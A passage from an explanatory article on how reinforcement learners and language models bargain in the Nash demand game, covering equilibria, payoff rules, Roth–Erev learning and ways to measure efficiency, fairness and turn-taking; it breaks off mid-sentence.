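# How reinforcement learners and language models divide a resource in Nash demand games

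## The demand game and why learning decides its outcome

The Nash demand game is a model of bargaining in which two players simultaneously demand shares of a resource, without communicating. If the demands fit within the resource, each player receives what it demanded; otherwise both get nothing. Economists and philosophers use the game to study how societies arrive at conventions about pay, housework and other joint products, and machine-learning researchers now have artificial agents play it and similar games. Many divisions are stable under its rules, so the one that a pair of agents reaches depends largely on how they learn.

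The demand game is named after the mathematician John Nash. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950), later published in *Econometrica* (Nash, 1953), he proposed two ways to predict how a negotiation ends. One starts from axioms that any reasonable solution should satisfy. The other, which includes the demand game, models the negotiation itself as a game in which each player chooses for itself.

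### The rules and the ten-unit game

Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two demands and $q$ for the size of the resource. Player $i$ earns

$$R_i(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}x_i & \text{if } x_1+x_2\le q\\ d_i & \text{if } x_1+x_2>q\end{cases}$$

The disagreement payoff $d_i$ is what player $i$ gets when bargaining fails. It is usually set to zero for both players, as in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020). When the players are identical, with the same disagreement payoff and the same value for each unit, the game is also called divide-the-dollar (Freeborn, 2022, *The Invention of New Strategies in Bargaining Games*). If the demands add up to less than $q$, nobody receives the remainder, so demanding too little also wastes part of the resource.

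*Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) simplifies the game enough to fit in a small table. The resource is worth 10 units and each player may demand 4, 5 or 6. In each cell, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 demands 4 | Player 2 demands 5 | Player 2 demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 demands 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
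| Player 1 demands 5 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 demands 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The three cells with zeros are collisions, where the demands add up to more than the resource. A player who demands 4 always earns 4. A player who demands 6 earns 6 only if the partner demands 4, and otherwise earns nothing.

The zero payoffs for disagreement affect which splits are stable. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the disagreement payoff as a fallback that designers of learning agents must specify but usually leave implicit. Suppose player 1 could collect 4.5 units elsewhere whenever the two demands were incompatible. It would then prefer disagreement to accepting 4, so the split that gives it 4 and its partner 6 would no longer be stable.

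### Three equilibria and no agreed way to choose

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it the same way for learning agents, with "policy" (the agent's rule for choosing actions) in place of "choice".

The ten-unit game has three equilibria in which players make fixed demands: (5,5), (4,6) and (6,4). At (5,5), a player who drops to 4 loses a unit, and a player who raises its demand to 6 causes a collision and gets nothing. At (6,4), the player demanding 6 can only lower its demand and get less, and the player demanding 4 causes a collision if it asks for more. The same is true of (4,6) with the players swapped. In every other cell, at least one player could gain by changing its demand. At (4,4) either player could demand 6, at (4,5) the first player could demand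 5, and in a collision at least one player could lower its demand and receive a share.

All three equilibria are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that any change that makes one player better off makes the other worse off. So there are no unclaimed units to offer a player in return for agreeing. Player 1 prefers (6,4), player 2 prefers (4,6), and both prefer either of these to a collision. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls any game with this structure a bargaining problem and contrasts it with games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where it is obvious what "cooperating" would be.

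The difficulty gets worse if players may demand any fraction of the resource, because every division that uses up the whole resource is then an equilibrium. So is the pair in which both players demand everything, since neither can gain by lowering their demand alone. Nash knew that the game generally has "an infinite number of inequivalent equilibrium points" and suggested a way to pick one. He replaced the sudden drop to zero with a steep slope, so that demands slightly over the limit still earn something. As the slope is made steeper and steeper, the equilibrium that remains is the division that maximises the product of the players' gains. For identical players this is the equal split. In the ten-unit game, the product is 25 for a 5–5 split and 24 for a 6–4 split.

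Duman and Trockel argue that this procedure assumes much of what it appears to prove. They let one player lose less than the other from overshooting, and the surviving equilibrium now maximises $x_1^{\alpha}x_2^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ measures the asymmetry. With ten units and $\alpha=0.6$, the resulting division is (6,4). Any efficient division in which both players receive something survives for some value of $\alpha$. Their point is that a symmetric slope assumes equality just as much as their asymmetric one assumes inequality. A symmetric slope does seem the natural default for two identical machines, but it still describes a disturbance to the payoffs, which a particular learning process may not resemble.

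Agents that compute equilibria while they learn have the same problem. In Nash-Q learning, each agent estimates the payoffs, solves for an equilibrium and updates its estimates as if everyone will play it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), agents may select different equilibria when several exist, and their estimates can then diverge. In the ten-unit game, each player could compute the equilibrium in which it gets 6, and together they would demand 12.

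Another candidate is the focal point, an outcome that players pick without communicating because it stands out to both of them. Stastny and colleagues note that symmetric games offer natural focal points, and (5,5) is an obvious one. It stands out to a person, who can see that 5 is half of the total. But a simple learning program has only three actions and a record of the payoffs from each, so (5,5) doesn't stand out to it in this way.

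### How experience picks the division

If a player's partner demands 4, 5 and 6 equally often, the player does best by demanding 4, which always earns 4. Demanding 5 earns 3.33 on average, because the two demands are incompatible one time in three, and demanding 6 earns 2 on average. But a partner facing the same odds will also drift toward 4, which changes the odds for whichever player is slower to settle. Once the partner demands 4 in more than two out of three rounds, demanding 6 earns more on average than demanding 4. It also earns more than demanding 5 if the partner demands 4 more than five times as often as 5.

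The equal split has its own region of attraction. Demanding 5 is the best reply to a partner who demands 6 less than a fifth of the time and demands 5 more than a fifth as often as 4. Which region a pair ends up in depends on the starting point, how fast each learner learns, and chance in the early rounds.

Freeborn's simulations give an idea of how much luck can matter. In each of ten thousand runs, two identical learners shared a resource for a hundred thousand turns. They began with only two demands, everything or nothing, and invented others as they played. Neither player had an advantage on average across runs, but within a single run their average rewards differed by a fifth of the resource, which is the gap between 6 and 4 in a ten-unit game. About 15 percent of the resource went to waste. These averages include the clumsy early turns of each run, so learners that start with a sensible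 set of demands might do better. Still, nothing distinguished the players beforehand, so the inequality must have come from the history of play.

### Three kinds of player

The simplest players are reinforcement learners with a short table of numbers. A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts toward the actions that have been rewarded. Freeborn's learners follow the Roth–Erev rule, under which an agent picks each action with probability proportional to the reward that the action has accumulated. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 10 on each of the demands 4, 5 and 6, so that it picks each a third of the time. It demands 6, its partner demands 4, and it earns 6. The weight on 6 rises to 16 out of a total of 36, so the agent will now demand 6 about 44 percent of the time. A collision leaves the weights unchanged. The agent has no notion of fairness and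 no model of its partner. It is an independent learner, which means that it updates only on its own reward and treats the other player as part of the environment.

Deep reinforcement learners replace the table with a neural network, a large adjustable function that maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the network to raise the total reward over many rounds. Because the network can take the history of play as an input, the agent can learn conditional behaviour, such as conceding to a stubborn partner or punishing a greedy one, which a table of three weights cannot represent. Some deep learners are independent learners in the sense above. Others use information about their partner. Stastny and colleagues study methods that take account of the partner's learning or that build in a welfare function, a rule for ranking joint outcomes, but they test these methods on other bargaining problems,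 not on the demand game.

Language models differ from both because they start with habits from their training. They have learned from human text, much of which treats an even split as decent, and developers have then trained them further to behave well. *Outraged AI* (2025), in which models could pay to punish unfair allocations, suggests that models give equality a special status. People punished more as the allocation grew more unequal, whereas the models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14 and then stayed high. The models tested, among them GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, and punishing an unequal split is a different task from choosing one's own demand.

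When models do choose a demand, they stick to an equal split less consistently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, put 25 models through 38 games, including the Nash demand game. Against other models, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent of the resource, with many models asking for less than half. Two players who each demand 40 percent never exceed the total, but they leave 20 percent unclaimed every round. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), in reviewing earlier work, reports that language models reproduce human choices in fairness experiments but that model-specific biases persist. It is unclear how much of this behavior comes from the pretraining text and how much from later training, and Affonso concedes that he cannot identify the cause from his comparisons.

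For all three kinds of player, the outcome depends on who plays whom. Self-play is play between agents that trained together, or between copies of one agent. Cross-play is play between agents that trained separately, as when two companies each build a negotiator and the two first meet in use. A pair that settled on (6,4) during training does well in self-play, but if the player who learned to take 6 meets its counterpart from another pair, both demand 6, which adds up to more than the 10 available. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) tested both self-play and cross-play in 276 pairings of 23 language models. Across its cooperation games, which included divide-the-dollar, pairs with more similar internal representations tended to cooperate better. This gives some reason to doubt that a model's success with its own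 copy will carry over to play with other models.

### Where repeated play can end up

Repetition turns a demand into a kind of message. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) models players who see the previous round's demands and adapt: if one player leaves part of the resource unclaimed, the other may ask for more next time. Some pairs settle into a convention, a stable pattern of demands that each player expects and that neither gains by leaving alone. Others never settle. The main possibilities in the ten-unit game are these:

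- Equal split. Both players demand 5 in every round. Each earns 5 and nothing goes to waste.
- Unequal convention. Player 1 always demands 6 and player 2 always demands 4. Nothing goes to waste here either, and player 2 would only hurt itself by holding out for a single round.
- Wasteful convention. Each player independently demands 4 in two rounds out of three, at random, and 6 in the rest. Each averages 4, so 2 units in ten are lost, yet no other demand would earn either player more.
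- Turn-taking. The players alternate between (6,4) and (4,6). Each averages 5 without waste, as long as both keep to the same schedule.
- Cycling. Both players demand 4, see room for more, jump to 6 together, collide and retreat to 4. Each averages 2, and a player who noticed the pattern could do better by breaking it.

The wasteful convention needs randomness because no fixed pair of demands in this small game is both wasteful and an equilibrium. A population can produce the same pattern without any individual randomising if some members always demand 6 and others always demand 4. In practice, waste can also persist because learners adjust slowly, even when one of them would gain by changing its demand. Average payoffs do not always distinguish these patterns. Equal splitting and turn-taking both give each player an average of 5, so the round-by-round demands are needed to identify which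 one a pair has learned.

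## Setting up a repeated game and scoring the result

Two pairs of agents that learn by the same rule can divide a resource differently if they play different versions of the game. The demands players can make, the payoff when those demands exceed the resource, and the information each player receives all affect which outcomes are stable and how easily learners find them.

### The grid of demands

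In the ten-unit game, players may ask for 4, 5 or 6, so the most unequal efficient split is 6–4. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* also divides 10 units but allows every whole number from 1 to 9. This gives nine efficient equilibria, from (1,9) to (9,1), and a player can get stuck at one that gives it only a tenth of the resource. If players could not ask for 5, they could not split the resource equally in any single round.

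The efficiency that players reach by chance also depends on the grid. Two players who choose at random from 4, 5 and 6 collect 62 percent of the resource on average. They collect 41 percent when the demands run from 1 to 9, and 33 percent when they can demand any fraction of the resource. An efficiency of 60 percent is therefore slightly worse than random play on the smallest grid and much better than random play on the other two.

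Continuous demands also make waste harder to interpret. In *Efficiency and fairness trade-offs in two player bargaining games*, Freeborn (2023) lets players invent demands by drawing any amount between nothing and the whole resource. Two such demands have almost no chance of adding up to exactly the total, so some waste remains even when both players have settled, and not all of it should be counted as a failure to coordinate.

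### What players earn after a collision

The demand game has a strict rule: a collision pays nothing. Some recent training studies use a proportional rule instead. If player $a$ asks for $p_a$ of $q$ units and player $b$ asks for $p_b$, player $a$ receives

$$\frac{q\,p_a}{\max(q,\;p_a+p_b)}$$

If the demands total at most $q$, the denominator is $q$ and each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, the players share the resource in proportion to their demands. For example, if one player asks for all 10 units and the other asks for 5, the first receives $10\times10/15=6.67$ units and the second receives 3.33. Under the strict rule, both would receive nothing.

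*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) introduced the rule so that every negotiation would yield a reward. Without the maximum in the denominator, two players asking for 1 unit each would earn as much as two players asking for 5 each. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) adopted the rule for language models, partly because it gives both agents a learning signal in every round. In the strict game, by contrast, a Roth–Erev learner learns nothing from a round with incompatible demands.

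The proportional rule is convenient, but it changes the game. As long as its partner demands more than zero, a player always gets more by demanding more. Asking for 10 is therefore the best choice, and if both players do it, they get 5 each. An equal split under this rule can thus come from two players who each tried to take everything, and it wastes nothing if both value the units equally.

The dilemma appears only when the players value things differently. Duque and colleagues give each agent a value of 5 for one item and 1 for another, with the values reversed for its partner. Take two piles of 10 units with those values per unit. A restrained player asks for all of the pile it values more and none of the other, and a greedy player asks for all of both. The payoffs in value are then:

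| | Player 2 restrained | Player 2 greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 restrained | 50, 50 | 25, 55 |
| Player 1 greedy | 55, 25 | 30, 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A greedy player scores more whatever the partner does, yet two greedy players get 30 each when they could have had 50. In the strict ten-unit game, neither player can gain by moving away from (5,5), but the players have to coordinate on one of three equilibria. Training that teaches restraint under the proportional rule may therefore not help two agents who each expect to be the one getting 6. Piche and colleagues found that agents were greedy after ordinary training on their version, but this doesn't show that the same agents would be greedy where greed causes collisions.

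Designers can also soften the strict rule by changing what the agents try to maximise while leaving the payout alone. In *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation* an agent's reward is

$$(1-\omega)\times\text{units received}\;-\;\omega\,\lvert q-(x_1+x_2)\rvert$$

where $\omega$ is a weight between 0 and 1. At $\omega=0$ the agent wants only its own units, and at $\omega=1$ it wants only for the demands to add up exactly. If both players ask for 6 and $\omega$ is 0.5, each has a reward of −1, and a bigger overshoot would cost more. A collision then carries information about how far the players missed. (The same paper prints a rearranged formula that gives −2 in this case, so anyone repeating the study should check which version the agents used.) An agent with a high $\omega$ that coordinates well has partly been told to do so. Its success is weaker evidence about agents that care only about their own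 share.

### Memory, information and messages

An agent with fixed probabilities for its demands, no memory and no clock can't take turns except by luck, because every round looks the same to it. Memory of one round is enough, since a player can then follow the rule "demand 6 if I demanded 4 last time, and otherwise demand 4". Two players who follow this rule and start on opposite demands will alternate perfectly. If both start on 4, they will cycle between 4/4 and 6/6. Identical agents with identical starting memories and no randomness will always make the same demand as each other, so an experimenter who wants to know whether turn-taking can emerge needs to vary the starting state or let the agents explore.

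Memory also lets players punish each other, which makes more outcomes stable. In a long repeated game, players can sustain roughly any average payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure against a hostile partner. That minimum is 4 units when the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6, but only 1 unit when they range from 1 to 9, because a hostile partner can demand 9 every time. With memory and a wide range of demands, theory therefore predicts very little about how players will divide the resource, and the result depends on the learning process.

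The result also depends on what players know about each other. An independent learner that demands 4 and receives 4 can't tell whether its partner took the other 6 units or left 2 of them unclaimed. If it sees the partner's demand, it can raise its own when units are left over. To aim for equal payoffs, it also needs to know what the units are worth to the partner. Piche and colleagues assign each kind of item a value of 1 or 10, so an even split of ten hats might be worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other. Their game Split No-Comm makes these values public. In Trust-and-Split, each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand that determines how much it values the coins on offer, and can send one message before the proposals. Failure in Trust-and-Split could therefore reflect poor communication or distrust as well as greed.

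Messages also seem to matter when people play the strict game. In *The role of strategic uncertainty in games*, Feltovich and Swierzbinski (2011) had people play a demand game in which one player could opt out for an outside payment. In one treatment the players could chat beforehand, and in another they could also sign binding contracts. Adding chat, and then contracts, raised efficiency and reduced both opting out and under-demanding. Chat doesn't change the payoffs, so at least part of the waste in the silent game must come from uncertainty about what the other player will do.

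Showing language models each other's reasoning lets them send messages, whether or not the experimenters intended it. Potter and colleagues used the strict rule, but after each round they showed each model its partner's demand and reasoning. A model could therefore threaten its partner by writing "I'll hold at 60 cents until you come down." We can't tell from their results how the same pairs would do if they saw only each other's demands.

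### Rounds and partners

Potter and colleagues ran five rounds, *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation* ran 60, and Freeborn ran 10,000. Five rounds may be enough for a language model that starts with strong habits, but they are far too few for a table-based learner to converge. Turn-taking also can't give both players equal totals over an odd number of rounds. In five rounds of the ten-unit game, players who alternate 6–4 splits end with 26 and 24 units.

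Players who know which round is the last may behave differently in it. In the greed dilemma, each player does best by taking what it can in the last round, because there are no later rounds to affect. If both expect this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before either, and cooperation can break down from the last round backward. The strict game is less vulnerable to this because all three of its fixed-demand equilibria remain stable in a final round, so two players with a convention can keep to it.

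Fixed partners can build up a private history and agree to take turns getting 6. When partners change every round, what a player remembers from the last round is about a different partner. Players then need a visible difference, such as a label or a role, to establish an unequal convention about who asks for more. Without one, they can coordinate on 5, or they can end up as a mixed population in which some agents demand a lot, others demand little, and some pairs make incompatible demands.

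### What ultimatum and alternating-offer games can show

Many experiments on fairness use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The responder knows the offer, so if it turns down 4 units out of 10, it has chosen to lose them, perhaps to punish the proposer. In the demand game, players choose without seeing each other's demands, so a player may lose the same 4 units only because it expected its partner to ask for 5 and the partner asked for 6. A model's rejection rate in ultimatum games is therefore a poor guide to how often its demands will collide with its partner's in demand games, though it helps show which splits the model will reject when it knows the offer.

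Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006), in *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, combined the ultimatum game and the Nash demand game in one experiment. The first mover stated a demand knowing only the probability that the second mover would learn of it. An informed second mover accepted or rejected the demand, as in the ultimatum game, and an uninformed one made a demand of their own. Suppose, in the ten-unit game, that an uninformed second mover will demand 5 and an informed one will accept 4. Demanding 5 earns 5 for certain, while demanding 6 earns 6 only if the second mover is informed. Demanding 6 therefore earns more on average if the chance of being informed exceeds five in six. So a player with the same attitude to fairness in both games might demand half in the Nash demand game and more than half in the ultimatum game.

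Alternating-offer games give players repeated chances to agree. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of economic games for language models, has two players take turns proposing a division while delay shrinks what each will receive. Each offer gives one player a share $p$ and the other $1-p$, so it always uses the whole resource. Players can't under-demand or make incompatible demands by both asking for 6, but they lose value by delaying or failing to agree. These games are useful for studying patience, persuasion and concessions, but they can't show whether two agents would choose compatible demands without communicating.

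### Measuring efficiency and inequality

Let $r_{1,t}$ and $r_{2,t}$ be the payoffs in round $t$, measured in units of the resource, over $T$ rounds. Efficiency is the fraction that the players actually received:

$$E=\frac{1}{qT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_{1,t}+r_{2,t})$$

Efficiency, the share of the available units that a pair earns, is different from the success rate, the share of rounds in which the demands were compatible. In one test in *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation*, a pair avoided collisions in 95 percent of rounds but earned 487 of a possible 600 units, an efficiency of 81 percent. The pair lost most of the other units by asking for too little.

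There are two natural ways to measure the mean payoff gap:

$$G_{\text{round}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lvert r_{1,t}-r_{2,t}\rvert\qquad\quad G_{\text{time}}=\frac{1}{T}\left\lvert\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_{1,t}-r_{2,t})\right\rvert$$

$G_{\text{round}}$ averages the gap within each round. $G_{\text{time}}$ compares the players' average payoffs over the whole period, so an advantage in one round can cancel a disadvantage in another. Dividing either by $q$ makes games of different sizes comparable. For a long run of the ten-unit game, the measures come out as follows:

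| Pattern | Efficiency | Gap per round | Gap over time | Mean payoff of the worse-off player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always demand 5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Always 6 and 4 | 100% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Alternating 6/4 and 4/6 | 100% | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Each demands 4 two times in three at random, otherwise 6 | 80% | 0.89 | 0 | 4 |
| Both demand 4, then both 6, and repeat | 40% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Permanent collision | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

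The worst scoring error is in the bottom row, where two players who always collide both receive nothing and both gap measures score them as perfectly equal. Freeborn explicitly accepts this result and counts such an outcome as maximally fair. That definition of equality is consistent, but it makes a fairness score misleading without the efficiency next to it. The worse-off player's payoff is a useful addition because it is low both when the split is lopsided and when the resource is wasted.

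Ratios can fail even more badly. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, examine a common measure that divides the lowest total payoff by the highest. If the agents collide in every round, all payoffs are zero and the ratio is undefined. The measure includes only agents with a positive payoff, so that one excluded agent doesn't force the score to zero. But with two players, an outcome where one takes everything then gets a perfect score, because that player's payoff is both the lowest and the highest.

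Measuring the payoff gap only within each round makes turn-taking look unequal. Players who alternate between 6/4 and 4/6 have a gap of 2 in every round, the same as a pair in which one player always gets the smaller share. The gap between their average payoffs over the whole run shows that they end up equal. But random switching also makes that gap small in a long run, so a small gap doesn't prove that the players are taking turns. A more direct test is the percentage of pairs of consecutive rounds in which each player gets 6 exactly once. Strict alternation scores 100 percent. Tossing a fair coin for the larger share scores 50 percent, and so does repeating the sequence 1, 2, 2, 1, where each number is the player who gets 6.

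Papadopoulos and colleagues developed several scores of this kind and tested them on groups of two to ten agents competing for a single prize. The agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Their payoff ratios often exceeded 0.9, but they did 34 to 74 percent worse than random agents on the main alternation score. Remembering who won the previous episode didn't reliably help. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, also report favourable fairness scores alongside coordination worse than chance. Turn-taking matters more when only one agent can fully enjoy the prize than when agents can split a resource 5–5, so the size of the failure may not carry over to demand games, but payoff measures can miss poor turn-taking there too.

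The remaining error is averaging over the whole run. Suppose a pair collects 60 percent of the resource during the first fifth of a run and 100 percent from then on. Its overall efficiency is 92 percent, the same as that of a pair that wastes 8 percent throughout. Freeborn's measures average over all turns so far, so they can give both pairs the same score. Early losses matter if the agents learn while in use, but they should be reported separately from settled play.

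Total earnings over a short game are similarly ambiguous. Potter and colleagues measure cooperation by each agent's total over five one-dollar rounds. Two agents that always ask for 40 cents earn $2 each. So do two agents that earn nothing in one round because their demands exceed the dollar, and ask for 50 cents each in the other four. The first pair is too cautious and the second made a single mistake, so they would need different remedies.

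Anyone comparing studies also has to check whether a higher score means a more equal or less equal split. The printed formula for "fairness" in Freeborn's 2023 paper is the average absolute difference between the two players' rewards, which is $G_{\text{round}}$ for a resource of size 1. The text describes "a higher number corresponding to outcomes that are more fair", but the formula gives 0 for an equal split and 1 when one player takes everything every time. The simplest explanation is that the formula is missing a "1 minus". Shapira and colleagues use a score that rises with equality, $1-4(p-\tfrac12)^2$, where $p$ is one player's share. Because it squares the distance from one half, a 6–4 split scores 0.96.

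### Telling a convention from drift or a cycle

A flat payoff curve is weak evidence of a convention, because learning can slow down before behavior is stable. If a Roth–Erev learner starts with a weight of 10 on each of three demands, a single payoff of 6 raises the chance of repeating that demand by about 11 percentage points. Once each weight has reached 10,000, the same payoff raises it by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The learner may still be drifting toward another division, but too slowly for the curve to show it.

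The following procedure separates the main possibilities:

1. Record both demands in every round. Drop the early part of the run and divide the rest into blocks. If the frequency of each pair of demands keeps moving in one direction from block to block, the players are drifting. Repeat with a different block length, since a block that happens to match the length of a cycle will hide it.
2. Look for repetition inside the blocks. Check how often the pair of demands in one round reappears two, three or more rounds later, and compare this with the same rounds in shuffled order. A strong repeat after two rounds could be turn-taking between 6/4 and 4/6 or the wasteful alternation between 4/4 and 6/6, so look at the demands themselves.
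3. Freeze both agents, switch off random exploration and let them play on from several starting histories. A cycle that continues is part of their fixed behaviour. One that disappears came from the learning or the exploration.
4. Keep one agent frozen and search for a better reply by the other, then swap them. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains, treating the partner as part of the environment is correct when the partner is frozen and wrong while both are learning. If either agent can gain noticeably, the pattern isn't a convention, however long it has lasted. The search must allow replies that use memory if the agents have any.
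5. Restart learning from the frozen point, both with and without a few forced deviations, and run it for at least as long as before. Repeat the whole experiment from new random starts. A convention should return after small disturbances, although different starts may well lead to different conventions.

The frozen tests matter most for agents with memory, because their average payoffs can match those of an equilibrium even when their behaviour is not an equilibrium. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) found that 76.8 percent of runs involving Q-learning ended with payoffs that a repeated-game equilibrium could produce, even though none of the algorithms it compared had a mechanism for punishing deviations. To show that a threat holds a 5–5 split in place, an experimenter has to make one player demand 6 and watch what its partner does next.

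## Running simple reinforcement learners

Roth–Erev learners' only memory of past rounds is their weights, so any division two of them settle on must come from their starting weights, their rewards and chance. This makes them a good baseline for agents with more memory or knowledge.

### The learning rule, round by round

Let $w_k(t)$ be the weight that a player puts on demand $k$ in round $t$. The player chooses demand $k$ with probability

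$$p_k(t)=\frac{w_k(t)}{\sum_j w_j(t)}$$

If the chosen demand brings a reward of $x$, the player adds $x$ to that demand's weight and leaves the other weights alone:

$$w_k(t+1)=w_k(t)+x$$

The table below extends the earlier example, in which player 1 earns 6 in the first round. Both players start with a weight of 10 on each demand. In the second round they demand 6 and 5, which are incompatible, so the weights don't change. In the third they demand 6 and 4 again.

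| After round | Demands | Player 1's weights on 4, 5, 6 | Player 2's weights on 4, 5, 6 | Chance that player 1 demands 6 | Chance that player 2 demands 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 6 and 4 | 10, 10, 16 | 14, 10, 10 | 44% | 41% |
| 2 | 6 and 5 | 10, 10, 16 | 14, 10, 10 | 44% | 41% |
| 3 | 6 and 4 | 10, 10, 22 | 18, 10, 10 | 52% | 47% |

Player 1 now demands 6 more than half the time, but it would earn more on average by demanding 4 or 5. Given player 2's current odds, demanding 6 earns an average of 2.84 units, compared with 3.68 for 5 and 4 for 4. The rule made 6 more likely after two lucky rounds, without comparing it to the alternatives.

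Whether the luck lasts depends on what tends to happen next. When the total weight $W$ is large compared with a single reward, the expected change in a demand's probability is roughly

$$\frac{p_k\,(u_k-\bar u)}{W}$$

where $u_k$ is what demand $k$ earns on average against the partner's current odds and $\bar u$ is what the player earns on average overall. A demand gains ground only if it earns more than the player's average. After round 3, player 1 averages 3.32 units, so its chance of demanding 6 will tend to fall. It would start to rise if player 2 demanded 4 about 68 percent of the time (and split the rest evenly between 5 and 6).

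With smaller starting weights, the same three rounds would probably have led the players to settle on 6 for player 1 and 4 for player 2. If both had started with a weight of 1 on each demand, player 1 would now demand 6 about 87 percent of the time, and player 2 would demand 4 about 82 percent of the time. These would also be their best choices, with player 1 earning 4.91 units on average by demanding 6. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, call the total starting weight the strength of the initial propensities. They set it to 10 for games with payoffs of up to about 10, and report that a strength of 100 slowed early learning but seemed to change little else. In the demand game, the strength could affect how often a lucky start becomes a permanent advantage.

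### Why Roth and Erev stressed the medium run

Roth and Erev designed their model around two regularities from psychology. People and animals tend to repeat what has worked, and they learn quickly at first and then more slowly. The rule slows learning over time because $W$ keeps growing, and it uses only information that players in an experiment would have.

They applied the rule to three games that people had already played in experiments: the ultimatum game, a game in which up to ten buyers bid for a single object, and the best-shot game, in which two players contributed to a shared good and only the larger contribution counted. The standard prediction for all three is that one player gets nearly all the gains. People approached that outcome within ten rounds in the bidding and best-shot games, but not in the ultimatum game. Simulated learners that started from people's early choices showed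 the same pattern.

Roth and Erev attribute the difference to the size of the rewards. In a ten-unit ultimatum game, a proposer whose demand for 9 is refused misses out on the 5 or 6 units that a moderate demand might have earned, while the responder who refuses it misses out on 1 unit. Proposers therefore learn to avoid high demands faster than responders learn to accept them. Once high demands are rare, responders have few chances to learn about them.

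This result is more relevant to the demand game than most ultimatum experiments are, because Roth and Erev simplified the ultimatum game for their simulations. In their version, player 1 demands between 1 and 9 units, and player 2 simultaneously sets the largest demand it will accept. Accepting demands of up to 7 is much like demanding 3, except that if player 1 demands only 5, the leftover units go to player 2 instead of going to waste.

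In this game, final demands varied widely across 100 pairs of learners with random starting weights. After 100,000 rounds, player 1's most common demand was 5 in 18 pairs, 6 in 23, 7 in 19 and 8 in 17, with the rest spread over 2, 3, 4 and 9. These learners permanently dropped any demand whose probability fell below 1 percent. When Roth and Erev instead let learners forget 0.1 percent of their weights each round and spread a little of each reward to neighbouring demands, player 1 mostly demanded 8 in 80 of the 100 pairs. In further simulations of this version that ran for a million rounds, player 1 moved on to demanding 9.

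Yet the two versions behaved much alike for thousands of rounds, and the people in the experiments played only ten. This is the main reason Roth and Erev cared about the medium run, which begins when the learning curve flattens. In their simulations it began after some tens of rounds, and in the ultimatum game it could last for hundreds of thousands. They also pointed out that small influences outside the model, which hardly matter while players are learning fast, can dominate once learning has nearly stopped.

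Their evidence only partly supports using the rule to explain fairness. Israeli proposers most often demanded half at the start and 60 percent by the tenth round, while Slovenian proposers stayed at half, and the simulations reproduced both patterns. But the simulations' starting weights came from what people did in the first two rounds, so the simulations help to explain how demands changed but don't explain why people began at half.

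### Learners that have to invent their demands

In Freeborn's 2022 model, learners invent new demands through an option called the mutator. Each player starts with a weight of 1 on the mutator and on each of the two all-or-nothing demands. A player that draws the mutator picks a random fraction of the resource, demands it in that round and keeps it as an option for later rounds.

The mutator never gains weight, so invention becomes rarer as the other weights grow. Total weight can rise by at most 1 per turn, so the chance of inventing something on turn $n$ is always at least $1/(n+2)$. Freeborn uses this bound to prove that learners never stop inventing altogether. But a player earning an average of 0.42 per turn has about a 1 in 45 chance of inventing a new demand at turn 100, and about a 1 in 42,000 chance at turn 100,000.

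Across Freeborn's 10,000 runs of 100,000 turns each, with the resource worth 1, the mean demand was 0.46 and the mean reward was 0.42. A player's average reward fell between 0.4 and 0.6 in 46 percent of cases. The average reward gap between the players was 0.20, which suggests that one player usually stayed ahead, since turn-taking would have cancelled out the gap.

The means also show roughly where the wasted 15 percent of the resource came from. (One sentence in the paper gives the waste as a fifteenth, but elsewhere Freeborn reports that the two rewards sum to about 0.85.) Together the players demanded 0.92 on average and received about 0.84, and collisions account for the difference of about 0.08. Each collision involves demands totalling more than 1, so collisions happened in at most about 8 percent of turns. At least half of the waste must therefore have come from players asking for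 too little.

### How a pair gets trapped

If player 1 has a few early successes with a demand of 0.7, player 2 then earns something only when it demands 0.3 or less, so a demand such as 0.25 gains weight. Freeborn calls the result an inefficient-unfair trap. Player 1 gets nearly three times as much as player 2, and 0.05 of the resource is wasted every turn.

As with a 6–4 split in the ten-unit game, neither player gains by moving alone to an equal share. Both would have to demand close to 0.5 at the same time, often enough to outweigh what they had already learned.

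One might expect the players to at least claim the missing 0.05, since player 1 could ask for 0.73 and still leave room for player 2. But the rule makes even this improvement very slow. If player 2 keeps demanding 0.25, the weights on player 1's new and old demands grow so that, on average,

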